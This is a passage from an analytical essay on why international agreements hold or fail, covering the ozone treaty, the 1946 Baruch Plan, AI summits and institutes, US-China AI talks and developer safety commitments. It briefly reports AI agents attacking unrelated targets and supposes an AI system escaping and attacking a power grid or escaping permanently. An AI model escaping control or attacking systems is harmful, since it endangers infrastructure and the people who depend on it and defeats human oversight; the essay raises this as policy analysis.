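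Substitutes for CFCs also made joining more attractive. Chemical companies had little reason to develop them while CFCs were legal and cheap. Once limits were coming, companies with substitutes to sell gained from a wider ban. If cheaper substitutes cut the cost in the example from 4 to 2, a country that also receives the payment gains by joining even if nobody else has.

The members could also tighten the targets over time. In 1987 they agreed only to halve CFC use by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. For chemicals already on the list, a two-thirds majority could make such changes binding on all members without another round of ratification. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* calls this flexibility a keystone of the protocol's success. It let governments sign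 a modest agreement while the costs were uncertain.

This is a bank run in reverse, in which each country that joins makes staying out worse for the rest. The same incentive discourages members from leaving. In the example, once nearly every country has joined, a member that left would save 3 and lose 10, and it would get no advantage from leaving before the others.

Producers could still violate the ban on CFCs in secret. Most CFC production had been illegal everywhere since 2010, but air samples showed that annual emissions of one CFC, CFC-11, rose by about 30 percent, or roughly 15,000 tonnes, in the following years. Scientists reported the rise in 2018. According to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, eastern China accounted for around 60 percent of the increase. Chinese foam makers told undercover investigators that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper.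 The Chinese government then inspected factories, closed illegal plants and prosecuted some of their owners. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about their level before the rise.

Detection took around five years, which was short enough to limit the damage. It helped that the cheats seem to have been private firms breaking Chinese law, so the government could stop them without giving up anything it wanted. The sampling stations were also in the right place, though their measurements could not identify the source of the other 40 percent.

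Some doubtful production continues. The protocol lets factories make CFCs as ingredients for other chemicals, and *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* finds signs of unreported output there. Carbon tetrachloride is also banned but has exempt industrial uses, and eastern China was still emitting about 7,600 tonnes of it a year in 2021 and 2022, according to *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*.

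### Who would disarm first in 1946

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. The offer grew out of a report finished that March by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with advice from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the report's premise that inspection alone would fail. Much of the work that leads to a power station also leads to a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions. The report instead proposed that a UN authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Any national plant of that kind would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

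The authority would also spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance". If the scheme collapsed and each country seized the plants on its own soil, the rivals would start from roughly equal positions. In the terms of Aarne and Petrie's model, this would have removed most of the gain from leaving first.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had put in charge of the negotiations, presented a harsher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto to protect them. Under his plan, the authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium as one of its earliest tasks, but the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the whole system of control was working.

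Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of the time, countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then pass laws against violations within six. Compliance checks would come only after the ban, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, and the veto would stay.

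Neither side could safely go first. If the United States had destroyed its bombs and Stalin had then refused inspectors, it could not have known whether he was building his own, and his army was far larger than the Western forces in Europe. The Soviet Union would have shown the United States where to aim by revealing its mines and plants, and the United States could then have dropped the plan and kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, made this criticism, writing that the Russians had only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that Baruch's plan required them to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

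Rivals who distrust each other can sometimes trade small concessions one at a time. That was difficult here because the two sides had different things to give up. The United States could scrap its bombs in batches and rebuild them if the deal failed, but once the Soviet Union disclosed the location of a mine, it could not make it secret again.

The expected length of the American lead mattered too. Senior American science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought it would take 20 years. To anyone who accepted Groves's estimate, the plan looked like giving up two decades of supremacy. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

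A better sequence of steps would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had begun a crash bomb programme in August 1945 and was hostile to foreign inspectors. Cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that he approved adding "special inspection bodies" to the Soviet proposals in November 1946, but later Soviet drafts offered only periodic visits to declared sites and almost nothing for finding hidden ones. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think that Washington had also lost hope by the middle of 1946 and kept negotiating mainly for propaganda. At the end of 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

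### Leads, detection and rewards compared

| | Value of an early lead | Chance of detecting a violation | Reward for staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Doubtful, since a secret arsenal could not deter | Poor: 15 years, and then only through a defector | A disarmed rival, which a hidden cheat enjoyed too |
| Montreal Protocol | Small: a few years of cheaper chemicals | Fairly good: about 5 years, through air samples | Trade and payments, which members could deny to outsiders |
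| Baruch Plan | Very large, in both governments' eyes | Poor, since the Soviet Union was closed to foreigners | Safety from an arms race, but only after the risky steps |

The ozone treaty, the agreement that held, had the advantage in every column, so we cannot tell from these cases which advantage mattered most. The germ treaty suggests that having little to gain from cheating is not enough to make an agreement hold when nobody checks compliance. The ozone treaty's drafters were largely responsible for its advantage in the last column, but they had the least influence over the first column.

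Governments believe that a lead in frontier AI is worth a great deal, as they did with nuclear weapons in 1946. Violations of an AI agreement would be easier to detect than violations of the biological weapons ban, but harder to detect than violations of the CFC ban. Negotiators could still design the third factor, the reward for members.

### What writers on AI take from each case

The Biological Weapons Convention is mostly a warning for AI agreements. *Governing dual-use technologies* concludes that such agreements will need robust verification, perhaps including on-site inspections and access to code and data centres. Finke recommends letting members of an AI agreement withdraw on four months' notice, so that they can respond if an outsider begins to catch up. Four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. The Soviet example suggests that a member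 set on winning would break the agreement secretly instead of giving notice.

The comparison with germ weapons may be too pessimistic, because frontier AI needs enormous numbers of specialised chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that inspectors could account for those chips well enough to notice a very large hidden stock, mainly by using methods that have already worked for nuclear weapons. That seems right for hardware, but Finke points out that better algorithms and training data would keep improving AI even under a cap on computing power, and an algorithm is as easy to hide as a microbe. An AI agreement might therefore be fairly easy to police at first but become harder to police, like the germ treaty, as developers learned to do more with fewer chips. Inspectors who asked to see code would also face the objection that defeated the 2001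 protocol.

Writers who want a new institution prefer to cite the ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes a joint body for advanced AI, cites the worldwide move from CFCs to safer chemicals as a precedent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that failed international safeguards. It is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the incentive resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade limits. Only a few companies can make such chips, so an excluded country would have trouble buying them elsewhere, but as with CFCs, it could regain access by complying. Export controls that exclude China regardless of its conduct do not give it that incentive.

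Refrigerators keep food just as cold with other gases in place of CFCs, but no known substitute for frontier AI would give a government the military or economic lead it hopes for without the danger. A country cut off from foreign chips also has a strategic reason to build its own chip industry, which hardly applied to CFCs. Jehn doubts that the lessons of the Montreal Protocol transfer easily even to climate change.

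Opinions differ most about the Baruch Plan. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), most researchers treat its failure as a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that a proposal that locks in one country's lead cannot look fair to its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues want to revive the idea of international control from before Baruch's changes. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty even when doing so would be in humanity's interest.

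All of them draw lessons from one failure, that of the Baruch Plan, which had several causes. The Cold War was beginning, Stalin wanted a bomb, and the US government no longer believed in its own proposal, so almost any plan would have failed, including a fair one. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, and advise studying how the decisions were made instead of relying on the outcome.

The starting positions also differ. In 1946 the United States had the atomic bomb and the Soviet Union did not, whereas Finke puts China's best AI models about seven months behind America's. Zaidi and Dafoe think a symmetrical bargain would have been easier to find if the superpowers had been equal. Two countries with frontier data centres could open similar ones to inspectors on the same day, an exchange Truman and Stalin could not have made. However, enlarging a nuclear arsenal adds little strategic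 value once it can survive an attack and strike back, while Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. If one country pulled far ahead, the two would again quarrel over who should move first, and the leader would have more to give up than the United States had in 1946.

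## How states have treated shared AI bodies since 2023

Governments have not yet tried anything for AI as demanding as the Baruch Plan. Since 2023 they have signed declarations, opened research institutes and held talks, but none has had to give up a model, a chip or a secret to take part. A state that ignores such a body gets no head start, so this period offers little evidence about what a state gains by leaving first. It offers better evidence of what governments were willing to sign and how that changed as the race sped up.

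### Four summits

Britain hosted the first intergovernmental summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union warning that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together and to meet again, but none accepted a limit on what its own companies could build.

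In Seoul the following May, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link the safety institutes that several of them were setting up. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on risk thresholds, meaning levels of capability that would be too dangerous without safeguards. This was the closest the summits came to setting a point at which a developer might have to stop. China attended the Seoul meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement.

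At the Paris summit of February 2025, the French hosts wanted to discuss investment and opportunity as well as danger, and proposed a declaration in favour of open, inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries and organizations signed it, including China. The United States and Britain refused, as *the new ai world order emerges in paris* (2025) reported. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government, by contrast, said the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Some critics suspected that Britain was following Washington, which the government denied.

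India hosted the next summit in February 2026. More than 80 countries and organizations endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. This was consistent with endorsing the declaration, which didn't create any global governance.

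The number of signatories roughly tripled in just over two years, while the commitments on frontier AI shrank. The growth in membership doesn't show that the summits were thriving, because a government gives up less by signing a vaguer text. The United States rejoined the signatories in Delhi, when there was almost nothing left to object to.

### Institutes under new names

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, to test frontier models and study their risks. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or free speech.

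Leicht writes in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the American government came close to closing its institute by accident. In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with regulation that had used national security as a pretext.

Both institutes have continued to work. CAISI's predecessor agreed in 2024 to evaluate models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The British institute has continued to warn about safety since dropping the word from its name. In November 2026 it said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on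 more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

CAISI's influence is less certain than its survival. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge, and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role. Brookings could not tell whether this early access would feed into CAISI's evaluations or run separately from them.

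Each of these institutes belongs to one government, but in November 2024 several of them formed a shared network, without China, to compare methods. The network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. Because its members cannot inspect one another's developers, closing the network would not make any rival freer to race, though governments would lose a useful source of common test methods.

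### A UN panel that Washington voted against

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarize what researchers know about AI's risks and benefits, and a global dialogue for governments to discuss policy. Neither covers military AI. A month later Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against them and accused the UN of overreaching.

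A panel that reviews research controls nobody, so the objection must have been to what the panel might lead to. That worry is reasonable for a government that opposes limits. The OECD, a group of wealthy countries, adopted non-binding AI principles in 2019. By 2024 they had become the baseline, endorsed by the G20 group of the largest economies and cited in national strategies. A state that expects a weak body to grow stronger will find it easiest to refuse it at the start.

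The panel published its first report in July 2026, just before the dialogue met in Geneva, where the United States had a low-level presence. A Brookings briefing summarizes what AI governance specialists said at a meeting later that month. Several thought Geneva had gone fairly well, and more than one called it the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. The dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, while the panel has three years.

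In the UN's consultations before Geneva, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. Most governments, then, worry mainly about being left without AI. A country that can supply chips and models therefore has a good deal of influence over these governments, and both the United States and China have tried to use it.

### Two clubs and an ultimatum

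Pax Silica is an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips, AI systems and the minerals needed to make them. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten more partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement there in favour of AI growth. Members get access to joint investments, and Washington has offered grants of $1 million to $50 million, beginning with funding for a system to speed shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports.

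China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Beijing presents it as a way for countries to build up their own AI, with the help of Chinese models that anyone can download.

The specialists at the Brookings meeting doubted both the Chinese organization and Pax Silica. They noted that the Chinese organization had few prominent signatories, none of them Western, and some thought it was more for show than a source of clear commitments. They also asked what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had no public plan. Neither the United States nor China is an entirely dependable supplier of AI models. Many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance about their access to American models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, and by August Beijing was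 considering limits on foreign access to some of China's best models.

That month *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. The draft said they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It did not name China, but an unnamed official told Reuters the message was "you can't have it both ways". Kazakhstan, which has large mineral reserves, was the only country known to have joined both groups. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether officials would change it first.

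Such a threat works only on countries that value the American group more than the Chinese one. Suppose a country gets a benefit of 3 from Pax Silica and 2 from the Chinese organization, for a total of 5. If Washington makes it choose, it stays in Pax Silica and loses 2. But if the Chinese organization is worth 4 to it, it leaves Pax Silica instead, and the United States would lose a mineral supplier it had recruited only weeks before.

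The ozone treaty's trade limits rewarded countries for reducing the danger, but the threat of exclusion from Pax Silica would not. A country could stay in by giving up its membership in a rival group, without making its AI any less dangerous.

So far, states have competed through rival bodies much more than they have left existing ones. The United States refused to sign in Paris, voted against the UN panel and founded its own group, but it did not leave an AI agreement whose limits it had accepted. Its January 2026 order to leave 66 international bodies was a much broader retreat. If the State Department sends the letter, though, this competition could cause states to leave, starting with Kazakhstan, which would leave one group or the other. Those exits would still not be a run, because they would result from a threat.

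The two groups also don't continue the summits' work. They compete for customers, suppliers and influence, and neither limits how fast its members can develop frontier AI.

### Washington and Beijing start talking

By September 2026, the administration that had rejected global governance was negotiating with China. In New York on 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls these contacts the two countries' first AI dialogue, although Biden administration officials had held AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024.

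President Xi Jinping then spent three days in Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ slightly in wording. The White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The difference matters little in itself, but it suggests that the two governments may also disagree about what counts as an incident.

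The summit between Trump and Xi produced no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

An incident channel would be most useful when an AI system escapes in one country and attacks computers in the other, because the victim might take it for a deliberate attack. Suppose American officials see AI agents attacking a power grid from Chinese servers and think that an accident and an attack are equally likely. If Beijing calls to say that it was an accident, they learn almost nothing, since an attacker would make the same call. But suppose Beijing also sends the information needed to shut the agents down, which it would always do after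 an accident but only one time in ten during an attack. The chance that it was an accident then rises to 91 percent. The channel will therefore work best if the two sides agree beforehand on what a caller must hand over, and some of that will be information that developers would rather keep secret.

The channel would do little to shorten the detection lag, because a government secretly breaking a future limit would not use it to report the violation.

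In November Bessent said the dialogue would also cover testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). More than six weeks after the announcement, he was still saying the dialogue would create the alert channel.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but did not mention agreed guardrails. The phrase "minimum guardrails" deserves little weight until one of the governments explains it. Euronews'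 *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

The day after the meeting, Bessent announced what sounded like a firmer result. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters story, he says the leaders agreed that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the same interview, he says they agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. These are very different promises, since a drone that chose its own targets during a battle would break the first but might be fine under the second. Xinhua's account of the meeting contains neither version.

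In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little, because neither wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war. A broader rule against fully autonomous weapons would require them to give up more, since a side that kept a person in every decision might react more slowly than its opponent. It would also be very hard to check, because an inspector who examined a drone after a battle might not be able to tell whether a person had chosen its targets.

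### A compact for the G20

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations should agree on one principle, that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

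The general principle should be easy to agree on. Xi had used nearly the same words in Shenzhen eleven days earlier, and the G20 includes both the United States and China. Disclosure and independent checks will be harder, because they would require governments or companies to give outsiders information or access. Trump could accept the principle and reject the other two as global regulation.

Britain also plans to seek this agreement before it passes its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported. This order makes sense if ministers fear that a law would drive developers to countries without one. But it means Britain will be asking others at the G20 for checks that it has not imposed at home, and if the talks drag on, it will have neither an agreement nor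 a law.

### What has legal force

The summit declarations and Pax Silica are not legally binding. The UN panel and dialogue can publish and discuss, but cannot order governments or companies to act. The Chinese organization's founding agreement may oblige members to support the organization, but apparently not to restrain their AI. Nobody has published a treaty text for the American-Chinese channel or the military promise, and the Manchester Compact is still a proposal.

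Meanwhile the United States has put binding limits on China. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said that the best chip China could buy was still Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that China had ordered few of them because it was building its own. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips remained unresolved when they parted.

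Officials who want a quick agreement have good reason to keep chips out of the talks, but this removes the most valuable thing Washington could trade for Chinese restraint. China would face the same restrictions whether or not it behaved cautiously. The chip controls also lower China's chance of winning an open race, which should make a future limit more attractive to Beijing. But they raise America's chance, and in Aarne and Petrie's model a leader that is confident enough of winning prefers to stay out of an agreement. Bessent thought a continued American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

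### Has the race sunk them?

One interpretation of these events is that the race is causing the shared bodies to fail. The United States signed at Bletchley but refused to sign in Paris, after a change to a president who said that whoever wins AI wins. Competition with China clearly explains Pax Silica and the August letter. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) conclude that the contest between the two powers has stalled discussion of global AI governance.

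That is good evidence that the race keeps governments from building strong bodies, but weaker evidence that the existing bodies are failing. No government is known to have abandoned a limit on frontier AI for fear that others would do so first, because there was no such limit to abandon. By its own account, Britain refused to sign in Paris for reasons that had little to do with winning a race. The United States changed course weeks after a new president took office, and he has withdrawn the country from bodies on climate, culture and trade, where nobody was racing.

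The facts better fit the view that these bodies were weak from the start. A summit declaration without limits, inspectors or penalties gives members nothing to rely on, so they lose nothing when another member stops taking part. Leicht offers a political explanation for the decline of the British summits in particular. Britain could at first set a narrow agenda about frontier safety because few other countries cared. Once they did, they had their own priorities, and France eventually took the subject "off the table entirely".

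Wilkinson and colleagues explain why nobody built anything stronger. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it wants, so it sees no reason to accept limits from abroad, and for now it prefers to shield those companies from regulation. China cannot accept inspectors because they would need access to confidential models and training methods. Leicht thinks the United States now shares China's problem, since both countries have begun to treat their leading models as strategic assets.

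These bodies have still had some practical effect. The American and British institutes have tested real models, and their agreements with developers, though voluntary and mostly national, have survived a change to a hostile government.

Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, objects to judging AI governance by the two great powers. Turbov's group at Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. The group expected the bodies to split along political lines but found shared priorities, such as accountability for automated decisions, data protection, security cooperation and help for workers. Their methods differed. To make AI decisions open to challenge, for example, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on human officials to authorize them, ASEAN wants people told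 when AI has affected a decision about them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense locally. Turbov calls these approaches functionally equivalent and argues that cooperation based on common problems will last longer than a negotiated bargain because it doesn't depend on diplomats staying on good terms.

The finding is useful for questions such as privacy or medical AI, where countries can help one another without first agreeing on a single rule. It is less relevant to a race, because none of the shared priorities Turbov lists limits how fast anyone develops frontier AI. The documents also record only what governments say they want, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, people who pledged generously paid much less when the danger threshold was vague. The bodies may have reached their priorities less independently than Turbov suggests. Turbov describes how the OECD's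 principles spread to the G20 and into national strategies, so some of the agreement probably comes from copying.

### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress toward strong shared bodies may become possible only when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore, perhaps after a financial collapse, an autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong target, or a loss of control over an AI system. They note that the Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to international norms on nuclear safety, and that the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks. In both cases experts had understood the danger for years, but governments acted only after the disaster.

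Leicht also expects agreements to follow events, and compares them with the naval treaty of 1922, which the powers signed only once the race had become too expensive. He goes further and argues that building institutions early is mostly wasted effort, because governments disagree about how important AI is, and each will change its mind, perhaps several times, during the years it takes to negotiate a treaty. The EU's AI Act began as technical legislation about a minor issue. When AI became politically important, heads of government took over and reopened compromises officials had already reached, and the law almost failed. Leicht expects the same to happen to any early treaty.

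Leicht argues that governments were not paying attention, citing an American plan to sort countries into three tiers and give only the first unlimited access to the best chips. Leicht thinks countries that understood the stakes would have fought over their places, but few did. That may have been a fair description at the time, but by 2026 governments were asking Washington for assurances about access to particular models.

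Leicht would prepare for the crisis instead, by educating more governments about AI and drafting short proposals that leaders could adopt separately and at short notice. The model is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country and had the support of rivals. Leicht concedes that the agreement didn't last; the United States left it in 2018.

Wilkinson and colleagues also want ready-made treaty texts. They disagree with Leicht about institutions because, in their case studies, crisis responses worked best when they could use existing organizations, experts and monitoring systems. They recommend giving the safety and security institutes formal powers to act in a crisis and setting up in advance the means to shut down dangerous models.

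Wilkinson and colleagues seem to have the better argument here. A frightening accident would raise each government's estimate of the damage from racing, which can turn the prisoner's dilemma described earlier into a stag hunt. But restraint would then depend on trust, which an accident could easily destroy, particularly if each side blamed the other. Somebody would have to establish what had happened and whether everyone had stopped. Officials could draft a treaty overnight, but they could hardly recruit, train and win acceptance for inspectors that quickly.

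Relying on a crisis also has problems. Governments were able to learn from Chernobyl and the banking collapse, but they might not get that chance if an AI system escaped permanently. A smaller accident might change behaviour very little, as the vaguer warning did in the Australian experiment. Chernobyl and the banking collapse also both produced rules, and knowing how often crises do so would require counting those that didn't. Wilkinson and colleagues include the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

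The September agreement gives this theory modest support. It followed months of reports about AI agents misbehaving, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on unrelated targets that alarmed Amodei, and leading figures in the industry had begun calling for a slowdown. None of this was a catastrophe, so smaller incidents may be enough to produce limited agreements, such as a channel for reporting future incidents.

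### Two powers instead of many

The remaining possibility is that the United States and China are replacing the wider bodies with direct talks. This describes American policy since September fairly well, because Trump opposes global rules but has discussed AI with Xi at two summits in two months. Direct talks also have a practical advantage, because almost everyone who could build the most dangerous systems works under one of these two governments, so only the two would need to agree.

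It is probably too strong to say that direct talks between the United States and China are replacing the wider bodies. The two countries held AI talks in Geneva in the same month as the Seoul summit, and Biden and Xi made their nuclear promise within days of the safety institutes forming their network. Direct talks therefore began while the wider bodies were still doing well. The direct talks and the wider bodies also deal with different matters. The incident channel doesn't assess scientific evidence for other countries or help them build their own AI, and the UN panel would not stop a cyberattack from being mistaken for an act of war.

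Direct talks between rivals might help the wider bodies. The specialists at the Brookings meeting thought that the UN would achieve little of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems. With nuclear weapons, agreements between rivals also came before a wider treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, agreed with Britain to ban most nuclear tests that August, and opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty to other countries in 1968. This is only one case, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments beforehand, but it suggests that direct talks between two rivals need not end negotiation with other countries.

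An arrangement with two members is more fragile in one respect. The UN panel carried on after the United States voted against it, but the incident channel would end if either government stopped answering. For now, the channel depends heavily on Trump and Xi both wanting good relations. When they meet for the fourth time this year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, they will also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce. A quarrel over either could lead one government to stop answering.

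## How AI developers have treated shared commitments

Several leading developers have gone further than any government by promising in writing to hold back a model they could not make safe enough. Anthropic withdrew such a promise in February 2026. Caution also hurts companies sooner than it hurts states, because a customer can switch to a rival's model in an afternoon.

### Leaving to build a safer rival

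Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 to compete with Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind a year earlier. In an email later made public in a lawsuit, Altman had told Musk that humanity was almost certainly going to develop AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They set up OpenAI as a nonprofit that would share its research. Its 2018 charter promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, but OpenAI has not yet named a project that qualifies.

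Amodei worked at Google Brain before he became OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post (2025). He and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that they hoped to reduce the risk from the whole industry's models by building carefully, publishing their safety methods and arguing for regulation. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works partly through hiring, because recruits who choose Anthropic for a safety practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take more interest in it.

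Each departure also added a competitor. In the baseline case of Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race among five teams is much more likely to end in disaster than a race between two. Amodei accepts part of this objection. He writes that a company influences others most when it leads, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

There is some evidence that AI developers adopt similar safety commitments, and some that competition rushes them. Anthropic published a policy tying its AI development to safeguards in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google rushed to release its own chatbot. We can't observe what Google would have done if OpenAI had never existed, or what OpenAI would have done if Dario Amodei had stayed instead of leaving to co-found Anthropic.

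Hirschman expected the people who care most about an organization's quality to leave it first. When they leave an AI company, they take their skill in building AI with them. If they use it to start a new company, the old one has lost critics and there is one more AI developer. That may be worse overall, even if the new company is more careful.

Musk also founded a competitor, xAI, which he incorporated about two weeks before signing the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. This wasn't necessarily hypocritical, since the letter asked every laboratory to pause and he may have expected the others to ignore it, as they did.

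### Promises made together

Developers have joined three main sets of shared commitments besides the White House accord. The table shows the position at the end of 2025.

| Commitment | What members promised | Who joined | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | To support safety research and share information about threats | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, then Amazon and Meta | xAI and the Chinese developers |
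| Seoul commitments, 2024 | To publish safety limits and hold back any model that can't stay within them | 16 companies, later 20, including xAI and China's Zhipu | DeepSeek and Alibaba |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | To assess and reduce severe risks, as a way of complying with EU law | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others; xAI for the safety chapter only | Meta and the Chinese developers |

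DeepSeek and Alibaba are not in the table, but both signed a set of Chinese safety commitments in December 2024.

The Seoul commitments come closest to a joint limit on development. Each company agreed to decide which risks it would find intolerable, to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below its own thresholds. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by the end of 2025. Because each company sets its own thresholds, it can loosen them and still claim to be keeping its commitment.

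Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish the safety report that normally accompanies a launch until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, which it denied. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping an earlier set of promises, made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. A company may do more than it discloses, especially about security, so these scores measure openness better than safety, though rivals can respond only to what they see.

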